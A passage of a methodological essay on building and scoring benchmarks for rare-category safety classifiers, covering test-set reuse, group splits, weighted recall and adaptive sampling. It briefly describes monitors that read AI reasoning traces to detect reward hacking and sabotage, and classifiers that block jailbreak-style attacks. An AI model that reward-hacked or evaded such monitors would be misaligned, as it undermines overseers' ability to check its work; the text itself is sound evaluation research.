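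None of these prompt-optimisation experiments tested a safety classifier. Gate's evaluation comes closer, though it tuned a threshold rather than a prompt. With one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, Gate had an F1 of 80.2% on BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts, compared with 88.0% for the best competitor. Goehausen and Sousa then used the BIPIA prompts to reset the threshold so that Gate matched a competitor's false positive rate of 0%. Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%, which put it ahead. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same prompts used for scoring overstates F1 slightly. Some of the 11.7-point rise is probably real, since a threshold suited to BIPIA should also work better on new prompts of the same kind.

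Keeping the examples separate doesn't prevent inflated scores if a developer reuses the judge. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reordered search systems' results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 when Umbrela also did the grading, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgements. The reordering did improve the results, but by much less than Umbrela's scores suggested. A developer who revises a detection prompt using one model's labels and then tests it against labels from the same model would face a similar problem, even with new conversations.

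### Repeated testing on one fixed set

Developers of image classifiers have used the same few public test sets for years, so if repeated testing alone caused severe overfitting, it should be obvious in these classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

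Despite these drops, the study is evidence against overfitting from repeated testing. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by larger margins. If developers had fitted their models to the old test sets, much of the apparent progress should have disappeared on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. A lower score on a fresh test set therefore does not by itself show that reuse inflated the old score.

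*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. The paper compared competitors' scores on the part of the test data they could check repeatedly with their scores on the part that determined the final ranking.

These findings don't carry over to a category with 40 positives, because their test sets were much larger. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, CIFAR-10's has 10,000, and Kaggle's typically have thousands of items. The earlier example had ten prompts that share most of their errors and differ by luck on only 4 of the 40 positives. With 50 such prompts, there is a 96% chance that at least one catches all four, which gives it a measured recall of 95% when its true recall is 90%. On 50,000 items with the same proportions, the luckiest of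 the 50 prompts would score only about 90.2%.

This calculation counts only the inflation that comes from luck. A developer who reads the errors after each test can also write rules for the two positives that every prompt missed, and reach 100% without necessarily improving on new cases. This situation is closer to Mitra and Mahmud's experiment with the hearsay items than to a Kaggle competition, where entrants see a score but not the hidden labels.

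The large image tests are a better guide for negatives, at least at ordinary false positive rates. With thousands of negatives, choosing the prompt with the lowest measured rate changes a rate of 5% only slightly, but it can greatly understate a very low rate. If ten prompts each have a true rate of 0.1% and make independent errors, each will flag about 4 of 4,000 negatives on average, but the one with the fewest errors will flag only about 1. Its measured rate would be about 0.03%, so the developer would expect less than a third of the false alarms that reviewers will see.

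## Building and reporting a benchmark that limits these biases

A builder can prevent most overlap by separating design examples from test examples before anyone writes a prompt. However, each positive used for design leaves one fewer for testing, so a builder with only 40 positives has to weigh a possible bias against a wider confidence interval.

### Splitting before anyone writes a prompt

Suppose the 40 self-harm positives come from 28 users. The builder could proceed as follows:

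1. Group related examples. All conversations by one user form a group, and near-copies from different users, such as a poem that several people pasted in, join their groups together.
2. Assign whole groups at random to a design part or a test part. Here the design part gets 15 positives and the test part gets 25.
3. Settle the definition of the category using only the design part, then have reviewers label both parts by the final wording.
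4. Draw negatives for each part from different users. Record each one's pool, its chance of selection, and whether anyone checked it for self-harm.
5. Write the prompt, choose the model and set the threshold on the design part.
6. Freeze all three and run the classifier once on the test part.

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups its examples in this way. The researchers built a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning and judges whether it shows a behaviour the user describes. Their 25,503 questions to the monitor fall into 5,330 groups of related examples, such as attempts at the same mathematics problem. They gave each group an identifier and kept all of its questions on the same side of the training/test split. With an average of almost five questions per group, a random split by question would have left most test questions with a related question in the training data.

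Near-copies were not filtered out across groups, so two groups could still contain reworded versions of the same task. The main evaluation data came from different benchmarks than the training data, which reduced this risk.

They also froze each definition before any person or model assigned labels. Reward hacking was harder to define in advance, because the task description often doesn't reveal how an agent might cheat. In those cases they looked at up to three unlabelled reasoning traces, listed possible methods of cheating, and then froze the definition. The author of the self-harm prompt can use the 15 design positives similarly, for example to decide whether a poem about self-harm counts. After that the definition has to stay fixed, or the author may change it to fit the classifier's mistakes.

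A builder who records the type of each negative can score hard negatives separately. For sabotage, Yan and colleagues' training data contain 500 ordinary and 500 hard negatives. They discarded examples without a stable label. This is common, but it makes a test easier than real traffic, so builders who do it should report how many examples they discarded.

Testing only once can be hard because the first run may reveal a bug, such as a scoring script that can't read the format of a model's answers. The builder can reasonably fix the bug and run the test again, as long as they report both runs. A hosted model can also change without notice, so the builder should record the exact version.

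### What 15 design positives cost

If the classifier catches 22 of the 25 test positives, its measured recall is 88%, with a Wilson interval of 70% to 96%. That interval is 26 points wide, compared with 19 points for 36 out of 40. Reserving only 5 positives for design would narrow the interval to about 21 points, but the author would then see few of the ways people encourage self-harm.

Splitting the positives prevents the bias from reuse but increases random error. At a true recall of 90%, the standard error is 4.7 points with 40 positives and 6.0 points with 25. If we combine bias and random error by adding their squares, the split gives the smaller total error when reuse would inflate recall by more than about 3.7 points. In the earlier example, quoting 12 of the 40 positives inflated recall by 4.3 points, so the two options are close on this measure.

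Another advantage of the split, though, is that readers can see the random error in the confidence interval, whereas the bias is hidden and can favour one classifier over another. For example, if a developer wrote one classifier's prompt after reading the test positives and took another's from a public source, only the first classifier would benefit.

Ordinary negatives require no such sacrifice, but scarce hard negatives need the same care as positives.

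### Rotating scarce positives

A builder who can't spare 15 positives can rotate them instead. The builder divides the 40 positives into four folds of 10, keeping each user's conversations in one fold. The prompt author writes a prompt using three folds, tests it on the fourth, then starts over with a different fold left out. After four rounds, each positive has been tested once, with a prompt written without it.

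Suppose the four prompts catch 9, 10, 7 and 9 positives. Recall is 35/40, or 87.5%, with an interval of roughly 74% to 95%. The score of 7 is weak evidence that the third prompt is worse. Even if all four prompts had a true recall of 90%, there would be a 25% chance that at least one of them caught 7 or fewer.

The builder should set the threshold for each round using only the three design folds. Scores from different prompts may be on different scales, so calculating AUROC within each fold and averaging the results is safer than pooling the scores.

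One serious limit of rotation is that it scores a procedure for writing prompts rather than the prompt the developer will deploy, which is usually a fifth one written from all 40 positives. That prompt draws on more examples, so it will probably be at least as good as the other four. But nobody has tested it, and a single badly worded rule could make it worse.

The prompt author's memory is the bigger problem. The author has read 30 positives by the time the first prompt is written, and all 40 by the end of the second round. A rule inspired by a conversation in the first fold will still come to mind when that fold is the test set, so only the first round is free of this overlap.

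Four people could each write a prompt from a different set of three folds, but the prompts would then also vary with the writers' skill. A language model can instead write the prompts automatically, starting each round with no memory of the others. The developer can then run the same procedure on all 40 positives to produce the final prompt, so the tested procedure is closer to the one the developer will use.

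### Invented examples, new positives and hidden tests

An author can also write the prompt's examples from the definition alone, which leaves all 40 positives for the test. This works only if the author hasn't read those positives. Otherwise the invented conversations may paraphrase real ones, and a search for copied text won't find the paraphrases. Invented examples also tend to show the most obvious forms of a behaviour, so the prompt may be worse than one based on real cases.

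Collecting new positives avoids both problems. The developer uses all 40 existing positives for design, freezes the classifier, and tests it on positives found afterwards. Finding 25 more in random traffic would take about 25,000 labels. At Pinterest, sampling guided by a model's scores found 6 to 11 times as many positives per label. At that rate, roughly 2,300 to 4,200 labels would be enough.

The new search should also look for conversations unlike those already labelled, which worked best in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment. A test set collected this way over-represents unusual cases, so the builder needs to know each conversation's sampling probability to estimate recall on ordinary traffic.

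An outside organisation could also keep the test set. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, does this with BELLS, its benchmark of systems that screen prompts for harmful content. According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it publishes representative examples but withholds the full dataset, partly to stop developers from gaming the benchmark. A developer can't quote hidden prompts or write rules for them. Developers could still submit many versions and pick the one that scored best by luck, so the organisation should limit how often each developer can submit. Withholding the dataset also makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong labels.

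CeSIA's headline score leaves out borderline prompts and harmless prompts written in an adversarial style, because their labels are ambiguous. This makes the score less noisy, but some of these prompts are the hard negatives on which classifiers differ most, so readers need a separate result for them.

### Repairing a test that already has overlap

People often notice the overlap only after the test. The developer should then disclose which test examples the prompt's author had read, which ones are quoted in the prompt, and how many versions of the classifier the developer tried on the test set.

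The next step is to rescore the classifier without the shared examples. In the earlier example, this lowers recall from 90% (36 of 40) to 86% (24 of 28). The developer should also remove examples related to the quoted ones. If three of the 28 come from users whose conversations the prompt quotes, and the classifier caught all three, then it caught 21 of the remaining 25, a recall of 84% with an interval of 65% to 94%. Publishing all three recall figures helps, because the remaining examples may be harder or easier than average. The developer should also rescore any rival classifiers on the same 25 positives.

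The developer can also keep all 40 and rescore them, temporarily deleting each quotation from the prompt while the classifier judges the conversation it came from. If the classifier still catches 11 of the 12 quoted positives, it wasn't relying much on the quotations.

This doesn't undo the influence of rules, which can inflate a score without any copied text. A developer who records which conversation led to each rule can remove those conversations too. Without that record, a complete fix requires new positives.

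### Weighting by sampling probability

Even with a clean split, the recall estimate is wrong if most positives come from conversations that the classifier flagged and the builder doesn't weight the positives by their sampling probabilities.

Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages. Reviewers label 200 random flagged messages and 500 random unflagged ones.

| | Messages | Labelled | Positives found | Messages represented by each label | Estimated positives |
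|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 500 | 1 | 198 | 198 |

The classifier catches 100 of 101 positives, so its unweighted recall is 99%. Each caught positive represents 5 messages and the missed one represents 198, so its weighted recall is 500/(500 + 198), or 72%.

The weighted estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single missed positive. An exact 95% interval for 1 in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or 5 to 1,100 missed positives among 99,000 messages. Recall could therefore be between about 31% and 99%.

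Lawyers face the same problem when they have to show that a search found most of the relevant documents in a case. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways to calculate the interval. The usual normal approximation does badly when few missed documents are found. It gives 32% to 111% in the example above, and it gave 49% to 107% for one team in a 2009 legal search competition.

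Webber recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a weak assumption about the share of positives in each group, flagged and unflagged, and updates it with that group's labels. The method then simulates how many positives the unlabelled items might contain, and the interval is the middle 95% of the simulated recalls. For the self-harm messages, this gives about 35% to 96%, which is slightly narrower than the interval above, but the developer still can't tell from it whether the classifier is good.

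The recall estimate itself also tends to be too high in small samples. In one of Webber's scenarios, with 100 labels in each group, true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. If 1 in 500 unflagged messages is positive, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing no positives, which would make estimated recall 100%. Webber points out that this creates a perverse incentive, because developers who evaluate their own systems can improve their chances of a perfect score by labelling fewer unflagged items.

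The best remedy is to label more unflagged messages. If reviewers labelled 5,000 of them and found 10 positives, estimated recall would still be 72%, but the interval would narrow to about 58% to 84%. Webber found that using about 80% of the labels on the unflagged group gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall across several scenarios, but made the estimate of precision less certain.

Sampling guided by a model's scores needs the same kind of weights, which work even if the scores become less accurate. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores progressively worse at separating positives from negatives. Bias stayed below 0.3% of the estimate, while the confidence intervals became 27% and then 63% wider.

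### Adaptive sampling

Random labelling is an inefficient way to find missed positives, because 499 of the 500 unflagged messages in the example were negative. Adaptive sampling uses each batch of labels to choose which messages to label next.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a version for very rare classes. A model uses the classifier's scores to estimate how likely each unlabelled item is to be positive. The sampler then draws a small batch, favouring items whose labels would most reduce the uncertainty in the chosen measure. People label the batch, the model updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats. Each label is weighted by the item's share of the pool divided by its chance of selection, which cancels the bias from uneven sampling on average in large samples. Every item that could affect the measure must keep some chance of selection.

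The best sampling rule depends on the metric being estimated. Their formula implies that when recall is 90%, an unflagged message should be nine times as likely to be selected as a flagged message with the same probability of being positive. This is because finding a positive that the detector missed changes estimated recall much more than finding one it caught.

They tested the method on seven datasets with known labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest or joint-lowest error in estimated F1 on six of the seven. One task was to decide whether two product listings describe the same item, with 1,075 non-matching pairs for each match. On that task, random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured informative items. On tweets with about as many positives as negatives, random sampling was competitive. Adapting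 to new labels added little when the classifier's initial scores were already accurate.

Adaptive sampling can't guarantee that low-scoring messages contain few positives. Suppose 95,000 of the 99,000 unflagged messages have very low scores, so the sampler picks only 200 of them for labelling, and none are positive. On that evidence alone, the 95,000 could still contain about 1,400 positives, nearly three times as many as the classifier caught. If the sampling model misses the same kinds of positives as the classifier, the calculated interval may be much too narrow. A builder can reduce this risk by choosing some of the messages to label by ordinary random sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein also suggest mixing in random samples, but their reason is that it makes the labels more useful for estimating other measures later.

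Later researchers have developed similar methods under the name active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a version in which a second model, trained on the labels collected so far, chooses the next items, and the estimate accounts for people labelling each item at most once. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applied importance sampling, which also favours informative items and uses weights to correct for this, to descriptions of what neurons in a neural network respond to. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

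*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) also uses easily obtained predictions from another model. It calculates the error that the classifier would have on each item if the predictions were correct, and subtracts the average of these errors over the whole pool. When people label an item, the method subtracts this difference from the classifier's actual error. The differences average to zero over the pool, so even poor predictions don't bias the result, as they would if they were used as labels.

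Good predictions remove much of the random variation. If the correction has a correlation of 0.8 with the original estimate, it can reduce the variance by 64%, as much as collecting about 2.8 times as many labels would. If the correlation is weak, subtracting the full difference can make the estimate noisier, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest subtracting only half as a cautious default.

Their experiments used numerical tables and images, so we don't know how much the method would help with a rare text category. If the other model misses the same positives as the classifier, its predictions won't reveal those errors and the gain will be small.

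### Measuring false positives on production traffic

A company with a live product can also run the frozen classifier on its own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with Anthropic's classifiers for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the final system ran on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, recording what it would refuse without refusing it. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

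This flag rate includes any real attacks that were flagged, so it isn't exactly the false positive rate. But if attacks are very rare, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate, so 0.05% is a useful upper limit even if nobody reads the flagged conversations. Someone would have to read a sample of them to estimate how many flags were correct.

Public data can be a rough substitute for production traffic. For three other systems in the study, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These systems flagged 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. The public data gave the right order of magnitude but didn't show that one system would flag about twice as much production traffic as either of the others.

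The average over all traffic can hide high error rates for specialised users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first generation of these classifiers, reports a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic. It also reports false positive rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test. A chemist who asks advanced questions could therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

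In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues also used a group split to test attacks, taking about 7,000 test exchanges only from people whose attacks had never contributed to the training data. When they combined two classifiers, however, they chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks on this same test set. This probably inflated the combined classifiers' results only slightly, because they adjusted just one number using thousands of exchanges, and equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

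When a language model labels the traffic sample, its own false positives can inflate the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. This gives the labelling model's recall r and false positive rate f, which they can use to correct the measured prevalence:

corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

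With a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the corrected prevalence is about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction when the false positive rate is at least a tenth of the measured prevalence. At very low prevalence, a small error in the false positive rate can change the corrected figure considerably.

### Microsoft's study of eight risk factors

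A November 2026 study from Microsoft, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, combines many of these practices. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to monitor chatbots for behaviour that might contribute to psychological harm. They chose eight behaviours that a reader can recognise in a single reply. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a physical body or emotions. In the others, it encourages attachment, presents itself as a replacement for people, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user violate someone's privacy. The team wrote a definition of each behaviour, with exceptions and examples, before developing any detectors.

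To get enough positives, they used a tool that turned each definition into 20 subcategories, then generated 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered most of these. GPT-5.4.2 judged the replies three times for each behaviour, and the majority judgement became the label. For privacy violations, GPT-5.4.2 didn't reliably give a judgement, so it swapped roles with DeepSeek.

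The result was 47,062 usable replies with 373,873 labels, of which about 10,000 (2.7%) were positive. Each prompt targeted one behaviour, but the judges assessed every reply for all eight. This avoids presuming that replies are negative for the behaviours their prompts didn't target, although the judges can still be wrong.

One person then checked 2,959 labels on 644 replies. Akpinar and colleagues balanced the classes and sampled from different strata to include enough positives. The human and model labels agreed 92.4% of the time overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% of the time for individual behaviours. The researchers caution that these figures describe the targeted sample and don't measure accuracy across all 373,873 labels.

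They split the data by probe group, which keeps replies to the same underlying test case together. They divided the model-labelled replies 90/10 into training and validation sets, and the human-labelled replies 70/30 into development and test sets. They chose thresholds on the development set and used the test set only for the final evaluation. The test set would therefore have about 190 replies and 890 labels, or roughly 110 labels per behaviour.

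They also used rotation to check the small extra model that converts the trained classifiers' scores into probabilities. They divided the development set into five folds by probe group, fitted the conversion on four and checked it on the fifth. They then refitted it on the whole development set, so, as with the self-harm prompts, the final version wasn't the one they had checked by rotation.

The last detector in the table is a cascade. A simple linear classifier selects likely positives, and a reply counts as positive only if the language-model judge then confirms it.

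| Detector | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Small neural network | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.708 |
| Language-model judge | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 |
| Cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 |

The cascade had the highest F1, 0.79, but its lead of 0.02 over the judge could easily be due to chance. The interval for the difference in average precision between the linear classifier and the neural network ran from −0.064 to 0.054. Performance also varied between behaviours, which the macro average does not show. No detector had an F1 above 0.58 for claims of emotion.

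The precision of 0.86 applies only to this enriched test set, so they also ran the detectors on real conversations and had a person check some of the flags. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the cascade had an estimated precision of 76% and the linear classifier 38%, averaged over six behaviours. These estimates come from 100 flags, weighted by their sampling probabilities, and have wide intervals. On a small public set of replies from the research on delusional conversations, the cascade's precision was 97%.

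The Replika data also revealed a gap in the test set. The judge flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body. Of these, 77.1% contained actions between asterisks, as in "\*hugs you\*", compared with 25.1% of the other replies. The researchers had excluded explicit role-play prompts from the generated data, so the test set provided little evidence of the judge's accuracy on such replies. They would need more human labels, and perhaps a clearer definition, to decide which flags are correct.

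Akpinar and colleagues don't use the generated data to estimate how common the behaviours are in natural conversations, because the prompts were designed to provoke them. They don't report recall on the real conversations, because nobody checked a representative sample of the unflagged replies. They also don't treat a detection as evidence that a user was harmed.

Using a single annotator remains a weakness. Without a second person's labels, we can't tell how many of the 7.6% disagreements are mistakes by the model, mistakes by the annotator, or cases where the definition is unclear. A second annotator could relabel a few hundred examples with modest effort.

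The sampling may also inflate the scores of the judge and the cascade. The researchers presumably used the language model's labels to balance the classes before the human labelling. The human-confirmed positives would then come disproportionately from replies that the judge had already labelled positive, so recall would be higher on the test set than on the full collection. Weighting each human label to account for its sampling probability, as the researchers did for the Replika flags, would correct this on average, but the intervals might be wide because several behaviours have few positives in the test set.

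The flag rates reported on WildChat also need an explanation. The cascade flagged 1.5% of the 10,066 sampled replies, and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. But the cascade can flag a reply only if the judge agrees, so its rate should be no higher than the judge's. Either one of the figures is wrong or the judge answered differently in the two runs. The discrepancy affects the estimate of how often the detectors would raise flags in ordinary use, but not the F1 scores on the test set.

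### What to report

A report on the self-harm category could fit in eight lines. The invented figures below are for the earlier classifier that flags 1% of everyday conversations and 41% of supportive conversations about self-harm.

- Counts: 40 positives from 28 users, with 15 for design and 25 for testing. The report gives the same counts for every other category.
- Negative pool: 3,600 everyday conversations and 400 supportive ones, all checked for self-harm, with the method used to find each group.
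- Sampling ratio: 1:160.
- Recall at stated false positive rates in traffic: 22 of 25 (88%, interval 70% to 96%) at 1.2%, and 17 of 25 (68%, interval 48% to 83%) at 0.1%.
- Precision at several prevalences, using the threshold with a 1.2% false positive rate: 43% if 1 conversation in 100 is positive, 7% at 1 in 1,000, and 0.7% at 1 in 10,000.
- Hard negatives: the classifier flags 164 of the 400 supportive conversations (41%) and 36 of the 3,600 everyday ones (1%).
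- Real traffic: 120 false positives in a separate random sample of 10,000 conversations, collected after the developer froze the prompt. The false positive rate is 1.2% (interval 1.0% to 1.4%).
- Overlap: no user appears in both the design and test parts, and the developer ran the test once. If there was overlap, this line gives the number of shared examples and the recall without them.
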